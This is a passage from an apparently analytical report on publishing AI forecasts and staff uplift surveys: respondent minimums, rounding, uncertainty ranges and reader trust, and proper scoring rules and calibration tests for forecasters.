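The last term represents the third of progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up. With L = 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic's policy treats as dramatic acceleration. Redwood Research's low-confidence guess of L = 1.55 gives only about 1.2 times. Anthropic believes that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, whereas in this formula it takes an L of about 5.3. The exponent is also a guess, so the model is better evidence that the definition matters than evidence for any particular rate.

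Readers also compared figures that were not comparable. One commenter on the forum version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compared the 4× with the mean for Opus 4.6 (2.52× as a multiplier) and concluded that the newer model was 59% better. But the 4× is a geometric mean, while the 2.52× is an arithmetic mean. The medians, 4× and 2×, suggest a doubling, although different people answered the two surveys. The author later added a note thanking Anthropic for giving more detail about the survey in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

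### A larger survey with the same difficulty

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The four largest groups each had more than 30 respondents: academics and PhD students (129), software engineers (87), researchers (71), and founders and managers (48). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gains in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4× and 2× on three versions of the question. METR had designed two of those versions to give roughly equal answers and did not expect the gap between them.

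The sample's size does not make up for its weaknesses. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew of its earlier experiment, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

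METR advises AI companies to ensure "a sufficient sample size" but doesn't suggest a number. It places more emphasis on defining the question carefully and on asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of AI better than the people using it. Most companies have few productivity researchers, so this advice could easily conflict with a high minimum number of respondents.

### What a cut-off loses

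Redwood Research would also rather hear from a few employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from an unbiased sample of staff. In AI forecasting, the best-informed people are often a small group, such as those who have worked with an unreleased model for months. A strict minimum respondent count would keep their answers from being published while allowing those of a larger group that has never used the model.

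Publishers can avoid the rule by merging groups. Suppose six of eight people who have used an unreleased model think it could replace a junior researcher, while four of 40 colleagues who haven't used it agree. The health statisticians' standard would block the figure for the eight but allow the merged figure of 10 of 48 (21%), with an interval from 10% to 35%. The merged figure hides the most useful result, that 75% of the people who had used the model said yes, compared with 10% of those who hadn't.

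A cut-off also treats nearly identical samples very differently. If none of nine people says yes, the upper end of the exact interval is 34%, and with ten people it is 31%. Under a minimum of ten, one late reply would decide whether the result was published, and in a repeated survey a small group's results could appear in some rounds and not in others.

One advantage of setting a threshold in advance is that organisers cannot wait to see the answers, then call nine people too few if the result is awkward and enough if it is welcome. But a company can always choose not to publish survey results at all. In its assessment of the AI research ability of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic gave no staff-survey count. It relied on its own experience with the model, examples of failures from 886 everyday uses, and measures of acceleration that it left largely unpublished for competitive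 reasons. If outsiders criticise small surveys only for being small, companies may find it easier to stop reporting them.

### Alternatives to withholding

The easiest alternative to a minimum count is to publish the number of respondents with an interval, for example "11 of 16 (95% interval 41% to 89%)". Readers can then see how weak the evidence is, which removes most of the reliability case for a minimum, and no one has to choose between a minimum of 9 and one of 10. This does not protect respondents' confidentiality, and the interval covers only random sampling error, so the publisher still has to explain how it chose the respondents and what it asked them.

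Publishing every anonymous answer tells readers more than summary statistics do. A list of the 16 productivity estimates for Opus 4.6 would show whether one person or several pulled the mean above the median. Anthropic has already published two of those answers, the lowest and the highest, by reporting the range. But a complete list is more likely to reveal who gave each answer when the respondents are colleagues than when they are drawn from the thousands of researchers invited to ESPAI. Grouping the answers into broad bands and leaving out team and seniority would lower that risk, and most readers would lose little.

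Named forecasts need no minimum respondent count, because there is no confidentiality to protect and readers won't mistake one person's view for a group's. The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts under its members' names, so readers could see that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. They can also follow his later revisions, ask for his reasons and eventually score his forecasts. Redwood Research asks Anthropic for something similar, including the uplift estimate of Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

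However, publishing names also puts pressure on forecasters. Laster, Bennett and Geoum's *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999) studied economists whose forecasts appeared under their firms' names. Forecasts from the firms that stood to gain most from publicity tended to be furthest from the consensus. An AI company's employees might feel the opposite pressure, to stay close to their employer's position.

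For staff surveys, a sensible compromise is to require about ten respondents for any anonymous breakdown, only to protect confidentiality, and to announce this minimum before the survey starts. The company should also withhold the exact lowest and highest forecasts and check that nobody can work out an individual's answer by subtracting one published group from another. For groups that meet the minimum, an interval can show how reliable a figure is. If a well-informed group is too small, the company can ask its members whether they are willing to publish their forecasts under their own names.

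## What rounding and ranges do to accuracy and to readers

An interval shows readers that a number is less exact than it looks. Another way to avoid false precision is to round the number or replace it with a word. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and measure how much such vagueness reduces accuracy.

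### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Their data come from the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers gave probabilities for political events, such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions.

Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. Two bins match phrases like "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. With three bins, which match low, moderate and high confidence, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Seven bins match a list of terms that US intelligence analysts have used, from "remote" to "almost certain".

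Rounding raised the Brier score (squared error) in every group, so the forecasts became less accurate. The table shows the average increase across questions, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 6% (4%) | 15% (10%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 3% (2%) | 18% (11%) | 49% (30%) |
| Superforecasters | 40% (10%) | 236% (55%) | 562% (142%) |
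| Everyone | 2% (1%) | 12% (7%) | 31% (22%) |

Rounding forecasts into seven bins cost untrained people who worked alone almost no accuracy, while the best forecasters lost a lot. The average losses for superforecasters are very large partly because they are calculated by dividing by very small scores. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. With two bins, the 1% becomes 25% and the score becomes 0.0625, which is 625 times as high. The medians are therefore a better guide to the typical loss.

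Friedman and colleagues also estimated the fewest bins each person's forecasts could be rounded into without a detectable loss of accuracy. The average superforecaster needed about 11, each roughly nine percentage points wide. One of their regressions implies between three and four bins for an ordinary male forecaster of average age and accuracy. This probably understates how finely ordinary forecasters can distinguish probabilities, because small losses are harder to detect in people who made few forecasts. An hour of training in probability and working in a team each increased the number of useful bins, but education and numeracy made no clear difference.

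### Rounding 3% to 10%

Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 3% chance to each of 100 events, and three of them happen. The squared error is 0.97², or 0.9409, for each event that happens and 0.03², or 0.0009, for each that doesn't. The average, known as the Brier score, is 0.0291. If a publisher prints every forecast as 10%, the squared errors become 0.81 and 0.01, and the average rises to 0.0340, which is 17% worse. Readers would also expect ten events instead of three.

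The same shift of seven points matters much less in the middle of the scale. Rounding a well-calibrated 43% to 50% raises the expected score from 0.2451 to 0.2500, or by 2%. Forecasters who can tell rare events from merely unlikely ones therefore lose the most accuracy when categories are coarse.

Rounding to the nearest ten would turn 3% into 0%. This would raise the Brier score even less, to 0.0300 on average, but it would mislead readers into thinking the event is impossible.

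Rounding can also correct overconfidence. If events that a forecaster rates at 3% happen more than 6.5% of the time (the midpoint between 3% and 10%), rounding the forecast to 10% improves the score. Friedman and colleagues found a hint of this when they moved forecasts between 0% and 14% to the middle of that bin. The median score across all forecasters improved by 0.5%, although the average got 3.4% worse. Superforecasters' scores got worse on both measures.

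### When finer numbers carry no information

About half of the tournament forecasts were multiples of ten, and another quarter were other multiples of five. A person who answers only in tens doesn't distinguish 58% from 62%, so a decimal place in the median of such answers adds no information. Clements (2021), in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, found that US economic forecasters also clearly rounded their probabilities of an economic decline, but rounded their point forecasts of inflation and unemployment only modestly. He found little evidence that they rounded these point forecasts more when they felt less certain. Readers therefore can't infer from a round forecast such as "about 4%" that the forecaster was less sure than a colleague who wrote 4.1%.

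An average can be finer-grained than the answers behind it. If one respondent in ten moves from 10% to 20%, the mean rises by one point even though everyone answers in multiples of ten. Organisers should therefore let respondents type any number, combine the answers without rounding them, and round only the published result.

Extra digits do little harm to accuracy. A commenter on the forum post *Precision of sets of forecasts* points out that scoring rules give 39.845% and 40% nearly the same score. If 39.845% is correct, reporting 40% adds about two millionths to the expected Brier score. The reason to drop the extra digits is that readers may take them as a sign of care or knowledge the forecaster didn't have.

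The tournament is weaker evidence about long-range AI forecasts. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed. The losses from rounding were generally similar at shorter and longer horizons, but none of the questions ran for several years. Tournament forecasters also received scores, whereas a researcher who names a date for HLMI will wait decades to learn how accurate it was. In ESPAI, the wording of the question alone shifted the 50% date by 20 years, so rounding that date to the nearest decade loses very little. That argument doesn't extend to low probabilities, where the difference between 3% and 10% may decide whether a government acts.

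### Do ranges cost trust?

The economist Charles Manski argues that policy forecasters should publish ranges instead of single numbers, such as the one figure that the US Congressional Budget Office has traditionally given for a bill's effect on the budget over ten years. He calls the single-number practice "incredible certitude". Such a figure depends on assumptions that may well be wrong, and officials who see only that number can't check whether their preferred policy would still make sense at other plausible values.

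Many scientists and journalists worry that admitting uncertainty makes the public trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some also saw a range, and others saw a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

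The table combines the four online experiments. Effects are in standard deviations, and by a common convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Compared with the number alone | Adding a range | Adding a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A range made people somewhat less sure of the number, as it should, and hardly affected their trust in its source. A vague caveat reduced both their certainty and their trust more than a range did. Someone who replaces a range with such a caveat to sound modest will probably seem less trustworthy.

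van der Bles and colleagues then tried the range on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about it. Some versions gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (0.19 standard deviations) and had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* draws the lesson that expressing uncertainty in numbers when talking to the public "is fine", so the organisation behind ESPAI has little reason to hide its spread.

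*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of older COVID-19 patients who needed hospital care. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.11 standard deviations and had no significant effect on trust in the source. The paper also cites an earlier study in which a range around a forecast of COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results.

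Most of this reassurance concerns uncertainty about a figure, whereas an IQR of experts' medians shows disagreement among experts. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020) found that most of the harmful effects in its 48 experiments came from uncertainty presented as disagreement or conflict among scientists. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) similarly found that credibility rose slightly when communicators admitted gaps in knowledge (0.09 standard deviations) and fell slightly when they reported a lack of consensus (−0.12). Readers might therefore trust LEAP's forecasts slightly more when a range shows a typical expert's own doubt than when it shows disagreement among experts, even if the two ranges contain nearly the same numbers. These small effects are a poor reason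 to leave out the disagreement.

### Readers notice a range but not its width

In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range around the unemployment figure for some readers and doubled it for others. The width had no significant effect on how uncertain the figure seemed, even though a wider range means more uncertainty. Without context, readers may have been unable to judge whether a range of 140,000 unemployed people was wide or narrow.

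The second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in the UK, is the closest test to an AI forecast. Some participants read that about 591 people a day were likely to die of COVID-19 in the coming week, and others also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the number's uncertainty at 3.99 without the range and 3.94 with it. The range made no measurable difference, even though its upper end was almost double the central figure. Even without a range, people considered the forecast less certain than a similar figure for the past week, so they may already have discounted it for being about the future.

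Other experiments asked people which values inside a range they thought most likely. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found that the answers varied substantially. According to the *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which summarises this research, about as many people thought all the values were equally likely as thought the middle ones were likelier, and a few favoured the two ends. The group that favoured the middle values included more of the numerate participants. But *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that numerate people were more prone to treat all values as about equally likely, so numeracy doesn't reliably prevent that mistake.

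Some readers take one end of a range as the answer. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early American study that gave the cancer risk from a chemical in drinking water as most likely 1 in a million, with a possible range from zero to 10 in a million. About half the respondents thought the highest number was correct. *Seeing what you want to see* showed in two studies that readers' motives and worldviews also affect how they interpret an ambiguous range, though less so when the correct interpretation is clear.

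Readers could also easily mistake an IQR for the full range of plausible values. LEAP's IQR for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, is 2039 to 2065, which leaves a 50% chance that it will arrive before or after those years. Statistical agencies more often publish 95% ranges, so readers used to those would be especially likely to misjudge a 50% range. Adding a best estimate and a stated confidence level reduced misreadings in Dieckmann's research. For LEAP, that would mean printing "2050, with a 50% chance of falling between 2039 and 2065".

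### What "likely" means to readers

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the analysts meant. Wintle and colleagues compared each answer with the official definition by dividing the overlap of the two ranges by their combined span. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the ranges overlap by 10 points out of a combined 19, or 53%.

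The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words, and 66% for those who saw the official range in brackets after each term. Neither a link to a table of definitions nor a box that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the term helped much. In an earlier experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, participants opened such a table only one time in eight. If a survey defines its terms or explains its ranges on a separate methods page, most readers will probably miss the explanation.

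### The date that gets repeated

Works that cite a survey can leave out even a clear spread. For his re-analysis of the 2023 ESPAI, Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the survey paper, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Of the seven that gave a date for human-level AI, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates. None gave only the FAOL date, which was 69 years later.

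If the date had been chosen at random in each of the six works that used only one, there would have been a 1 in 64 chance of all six using HLMI. The sample is small and includes only scholarly works, not news reports. HLMI also resembles the milestones in other surveys, which gives authors a legitimate reason to prefer it. Still, some later writers used only one date even though the survey paper gave both equal prominence and showed a wide curve for each.

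Adamczewski concludes in his report for AI Impacts that printing two separate results is largely futile, because one headline will spread anyway and readers can choose whichever date suits them, so he merged the two questions. A single curve prevents readers from choosing between dates in this way, but it hides the largest known wording effect in the survey. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

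He also replaced the chart's confidence interval, which a casual reader could mistake for the range of expert opinion, with a band that holds the middle half of the experts' curves. A band containing 95% of them would cover almost the whole plot.

For text, he asks writers to give two points on the distribution and avoid the median year if at all possible. In his fullest version, automating all tasks or occupations has a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also includes the disagreement among experts, the middle half of whom gave between 1% and 60% for 2048 and between 25% and 100% for 2103. In a shorter version, he calls automation "unlikely (20%)" by 2048 and writes that it "probably will" be feasible (80%) by 2103. He says writers can round the years to 2050 and 2100 without losing anything of value.

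The shorter version puts numbers in brackets beside the words, the format that worked best for Wintle and colleagues. His shortest version, that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103", is weaker because it leaves out the probabilities. Only 60% of the distribution lies between those years, and a reader could easily miss the 20% chance of an earlier date, which matters most to anyone who has to prepare.

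Adamczewski did not test these sentences on readers. The experiments on ranges and words suggest that publishing a spread changes what readers can look up much more than what they believe. People who saw a range around the forecast of COVID-19 deaths thought it no less certain than people who saw one number did. Readers' understanding changed most clearly when Wintle and colleagues put the explanation inside the sentence. A spread is therefore more likely to influence readers if the publisher writes it into the sentence that journalists and other researchers will copy, with the probability beside each date.

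## How scoring rules and calibration tests work

Adamczewski's sentence gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048. The forecast allows for both outcomes, so neither could prove it wrong. But outcomes over many questions separate good forecasters from bad. A scoring rule grades each forecast by what happened, and a calibration test checks whether events happened as often as the stated probabilities implied.

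### Two scores for yes-or-no questions

Let q be the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, used in the tournament and Metaculus results above, is (q − y)². Some publications, including *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021), add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. The logarithmic score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both scores.

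A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. To prove this for the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q. They expect a penalty of (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. Multiplying out gives

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. Any other answer raises the expected penalty, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, because the slope of its expected penalty, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only when q equals p.

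The two scores differ most near 0% and 100%. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it 1%, the Brier score is 0.980 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. At 0.1% they are 0.998 and 6.9, and at 0% they are 1 and infinity. The logarithmic score therefore suits questions about rare disasters, where 1% and 0.1% are very different claims. But a single careless 0% makes a forecaster's average score infinite if the event happens, and many ESPAI respondents answer 0%.

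FluSight, an influenza forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, capped that penalty at 10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that the capped score is no longer proper. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who believes the probability of a yes is below about 1 in 8,000 would expect a better score from stating zero. Until the 2018/2019 season, FluSight also gave credit for probability placed close to the outcome, which made the score easier to interpret but was also improper.

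### Why absolute distance rewards false precision

The earlier point about absolute error also applies to scoring. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by answering 0% for any event they think is less than 50% likely and 100% for any event they think is more than 50% likely. The table shows the expected penalties for four different answers from someone who believes an event is 70% likely.

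| Stated probability | Expected distance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Raising a forecast from 70% to 100% reduces its distance from the outcome by 0.3 in the 70% of cases where the event happens and increases it by 0.3 in the other 30%. Under this rule, forecasters therefore get a better average score by claiming more certainty than they have.

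Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use real data to show how much harm a similar rule, the linear score, can do. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made by running a weather model five times from different starting conditions. The average of the five runs was typically wrong by 3.30 millibars, but the spread among the runs was only 2.13, so the forecasts were too narrow. They then looked for the factor by which to multiply the spread to get the best average score. Four proper scores gave factors from 1.62 to 2.41. The linear score, which is the probability density a forecast gave to the observed value, gave 0.05, so a forecaster aiming for a good linear score would have shrunk ranges that were already too narrow to a twentieth of their width.

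### Scores for percentiles, intervals and whole distributions

The score that Ray and colleagues used for percentile forecasts of COVID-19 is called the quantile loss, or pinball loss. For a forecast q at probability level τ, it equals

2τ(y − q) if the outcome y is above q, and 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below

Suppose a forecaster gives 30 as the 25th percentile of a benchmark score. If the result is 40, the loss is 2 × 0.25 × 10 = 5. If it is 20, the loss is 2 × 0.75 × 10 = 15. The loss is three times as large for an outcome below the forecast as for one equally far above it, which balances the forecaster's belief that an outcome below is a third as likely as one above. Expected loss is lowest when the chance of an outcome below the forecast q is exactly τ, so forecasters do best by reporting the percentile they believe.

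Two percentiles make an interval. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. For a 50% interval, α is 0.5, so each point of distance adds 4 to the penalty. For a 90% interval, each point adds 20, because a forecaster who claims 90% should rarely miss.

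Two invented forecasters give 50% intervals for a benchmark score, one from 55 to 65 and the other from 45 to 75.

| Outcome | Score of 55–65 | Score of 45–75 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 72.6 | 10 + 4 × 7.6 = 40.4 | 30 |

If the result is 60, both intervals contain it, and the wider one scores 20 points worse because of its extra width. The narrow interval scores better for any result between 50 and 70. If the result is 72.6, the narrow interval misses it, and the penalty for missing is larger than the wider interval's penalty for extra width. A forecaster therefore can't improve their expected score by widening every interval to be safe, or by narrowing every interval to look well informed.

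The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole distribution. For every possible threshold x, it takes the forecast probability F(x) that the outcome will be at or below x, computes the Brier score of that yes-or-no forecast, and adds up the results across all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. Take the earlier benchmark that will end up at either 20 or 80. A forecaster who gives the two outcomes equal odds has F(x) = 0.5 everywhere between them, so the CRPS is 60 × 0.25 = 15 whichever happens. For a point estimate the CRPS equals the absolute error, so someone who splits the difference and says 50 scores 30. The CRPS thus puts single numbers and distributions on one scale, in the units of the forecast itself.

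LEAP's respondents and the COVID-19 modelling teams gave percentiles, so a scorer has no complete curve to work with. The weighted interval score solves this by combining the absolute error of the median with the interval scores. With K intervals and median m, it is

[½ × |y − m| + (α₁/2) × IS₁ + … + (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

where IS₁ to ISₖ are the interval scores and k = K for the last of them. With many evenly spaced intervals it comes very close to the CRPS. For three percentiles like LEAP's there is one interval, with α = 0.5. If both invented forecasters also gave a median of 60, an outcome of 72.6 would earn the narrow forecast 10.9 and the wide one 9.2. The researchers behind *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* graded people's predictions in this way.

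Proper scores can still disagree about which of two forecasts is better. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, one forecast of hospital bed needs has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The outcome is 190. The first forecast does better on the logarithmic score because its longer tail made 190 slightly less implausible. The second does better on the weighted interval score, where lower is better, with 88.9 compared with 105.3 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first, so the second was more useful even though it gave the actual outcome a lower probability. Choosing a score partly means deciding which errors matter, and an organiser should do this before seeing any results.

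### Reliability diagrams

To test calibration on yes-or-no questions, an analyst groups forecasts with similar probabilities and calculates how often the events in each group happened. A reliability diagram plots that frequency against the stated probability. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the points fall on the diagonal. If events given 80% happen only 60% of the time and events given 20% happen 40% of the time, the points form a line flatter than the diagonal, which is usually a sign of overconfidence.

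The diagram's shape depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal groups, and the three diagrams have drastically different shapes. An analyst who is free to choose the number of groups could choose the one that makes the forecasts look best.

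The alternative from Dimitriadis and colleagues uses the data to choose the groups. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbours whenever the observed frequency falls as the stated probability rises. If 7 of 10 events given 60% happened but only 5 of 10 given 70%, the method merges the two groups and assigns both the combined frequency, 12 of 20. It assumes that events with higher forecasts are more likely to happen, which is reasonable for all but the worst forecasters. Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points might stray by chance.

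### Splitting the Brier score

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score has three parts. Suppose a forecaster uses a few distinct probabilities. For each probability f, let w be the share of forecasts that used it and o the frequency with which those events happened, and let b be the base rate, the frequency across all questions. Then

Brier score = sum of w(f − o)² − sum of w(o − b)² + b(1 − b)

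The first part, reliability, measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so a low value is good despite the name. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, and higher resolution lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the questions.

Three hypothetical forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and 30 of the events happen. The first forecaster gives the base rate, 30%, for every question. The other two sort the questions into the same two groups. In one group, 6 of 60 events happen, and in the other, 24 of 40 do.

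| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% on 60 questions, 60% on 40 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0% on 60 questions, 80% on 40 | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.172 |

A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't show which events are more likely. The overconfident forecaster in the last row fails a calibration test but still scores better than the base-rate forecaster, because separating likely events from unlikely ones improves the score more than overconfidence worsens it. Calibration alone is therefore a poor way to rank forecasters. Gneiting and his colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

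*Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (Cooke, 2022) uses coin tosses to show why the total score needs splitting. An expert who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 tosses gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. The whole score is uncertainty if there are 50 heads, but poor reliability if there are 100, which is a sign that the expert was wrong about the coin.

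The uncertainty term also makes scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. Someone who always states the base rate scores 0.25 if half the events happen, but 0.0475 if one in twenty does. The usual correction is a skill score, the proportion by which a forecaster's score improves on that of a reference forecast. Compared with the base rate, the second forecaster in the table has a skill of (0.21 − 0.15)/0.21, or 29%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the benefit of misstating one's probabilities becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

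Murphy's formula is exact only if the forecasts take a limited number of values. For other cases, Dimitriadis and colleagues measure miscalibration as the difference between the forecaster's score and the score the same forecasts would have earned after recalibration. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that this method works with any proper score for yes-or-no events and extends to percentile forecasts.

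### Interval coverage

For forecasts of quantities, the equivalent of a reliability diagram is a count of how many intervals contain the outcome. About half of a forecaster's 50% intervals should contain it, and about nine in ten of their 90% intervals. This test catches intervals that are too narrow on average, but a forecaster can easily pass it without knowing anything about the subject. For example, they could reach exactly 90% by giving 18 intervals so wide that they are certain to contain the outcome and two that are certain to miss it.

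Checking average width as well as coverage can still favor worse intervals. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a random process that alternates between calm and volatile periods, and compared three ways of making 95% intervals. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The method with the narrowest average width, 3.79, gamed the width check by shrinking its interval to a single point when the process was most volatile. Its interval score was 10.64, where lower is better. Intervals that widened in volatile periods had an average width of 4.00 but scored 9.55. The third method, which ignored the current state of the process, scored 16.09.

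A good score doesn't guarantee good coverage either. In the 2016/2017 FluSight season, one model's 80% intervals contained 88% of the outcomes and another's contained all of them. The first model looks better calibrated because its coverage was closer to 80%. But the second had the better weighted interval score, 0.25 compared with 0.35, because its intervals were about as wide and missed less.

Cooke objects that the CRPS lets an expert make up for poor coverage with sharpness. If outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecast spread evenly from 0 to 0.7 has the same expected CRPS, 0.197, as one spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, even though the second rules out twice as many of the outcomes. The correct distribution does better than both, at 0.167, which is consistent with propriety. But ranking experts by score can conceal large differences in calibration, so a scorecard should print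 the coverage beside the score.

### How little a short record proves

Suppose an expert gives 20 intervals at the 90% level, and 16 of them contain the outcome. The hit rate is 80%, below the intended 90%, but a perfectly calibrated expert would get 16 or fewer hits about 13% of the time. The exact 95% interval for this expert's long-run hit rate is 56% to 94%, so the record is compatible with both good calibration and severe overconfidence.

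Under a stricter test, an expert would be judged overconfident only at 15 hits or fewer, a result a calibrated expert would get about 4% of the time. But an expert whose intervals actually contain only 75% of outcomes would still pass this test 41% of the time. Luck would be a very poor explanation for the same 80% hit rate on 200 questions, since a calibrated expert would score that low less than once in 10,000 attempts.

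Testing low probabilities takes even longer records. If a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 5% chance and none happens, the forecaster may be well calibrated, because that result has a 36% chance when the true rate is 5%. But it also has a 12% chance when the true rate is 10%. Hanea and colleagues note that testing event probabilities takes many more questions than testing percentiles of quantities, and that organisers often avoid test questions altogether to spare the experts.

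All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, which is rarely true of AI forecasts. Benchmark scores tend to rise together when a new generation of models appears, so an expert who underestimates the general pace of progress will be too low on many questions at once. Suppose the 20 intervals cover five benchmarks at four dates each, and the four intervals for each benchmark either all hit or all miss. Then 16 hits in 20 amount to 4 hits in 5, and a perfectly calibrated expert would get 4 or fewer hits in 5 41% of the time.

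More generally, if the hits have an average correlation of ρ, n questions count as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. This is the same formula as for experts with correlated errors. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 questions count as about four. The same adjustment applies to a good record, because an expert who guessed the overall trend correctly once could look accurate on all 20. Bracher and colleagues report that the most common test for comparing two forecasters has no widely accepted extension for forecasts that depend on each other across places or time series. An analyst can at least report how many separate trends the questions cover.

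### Weighting experts by tested performance

Roger Cooke's classical model uses calibration tests to decide how much weight to give each expert. Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities of interest, such as future sea-level rise, and for a set of test questions from their field. They don't know the answers to the test questions, but the organisers know them or soon will. Recent studies have mostly used about 10 to 20 test questions.

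The percentiles divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If N is the number of test questions, s is the share of answers that fell in a range and p is the share that should have, the measure of mismatch is

2N × [sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four ranges]

The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large. A chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives that probability approximately.

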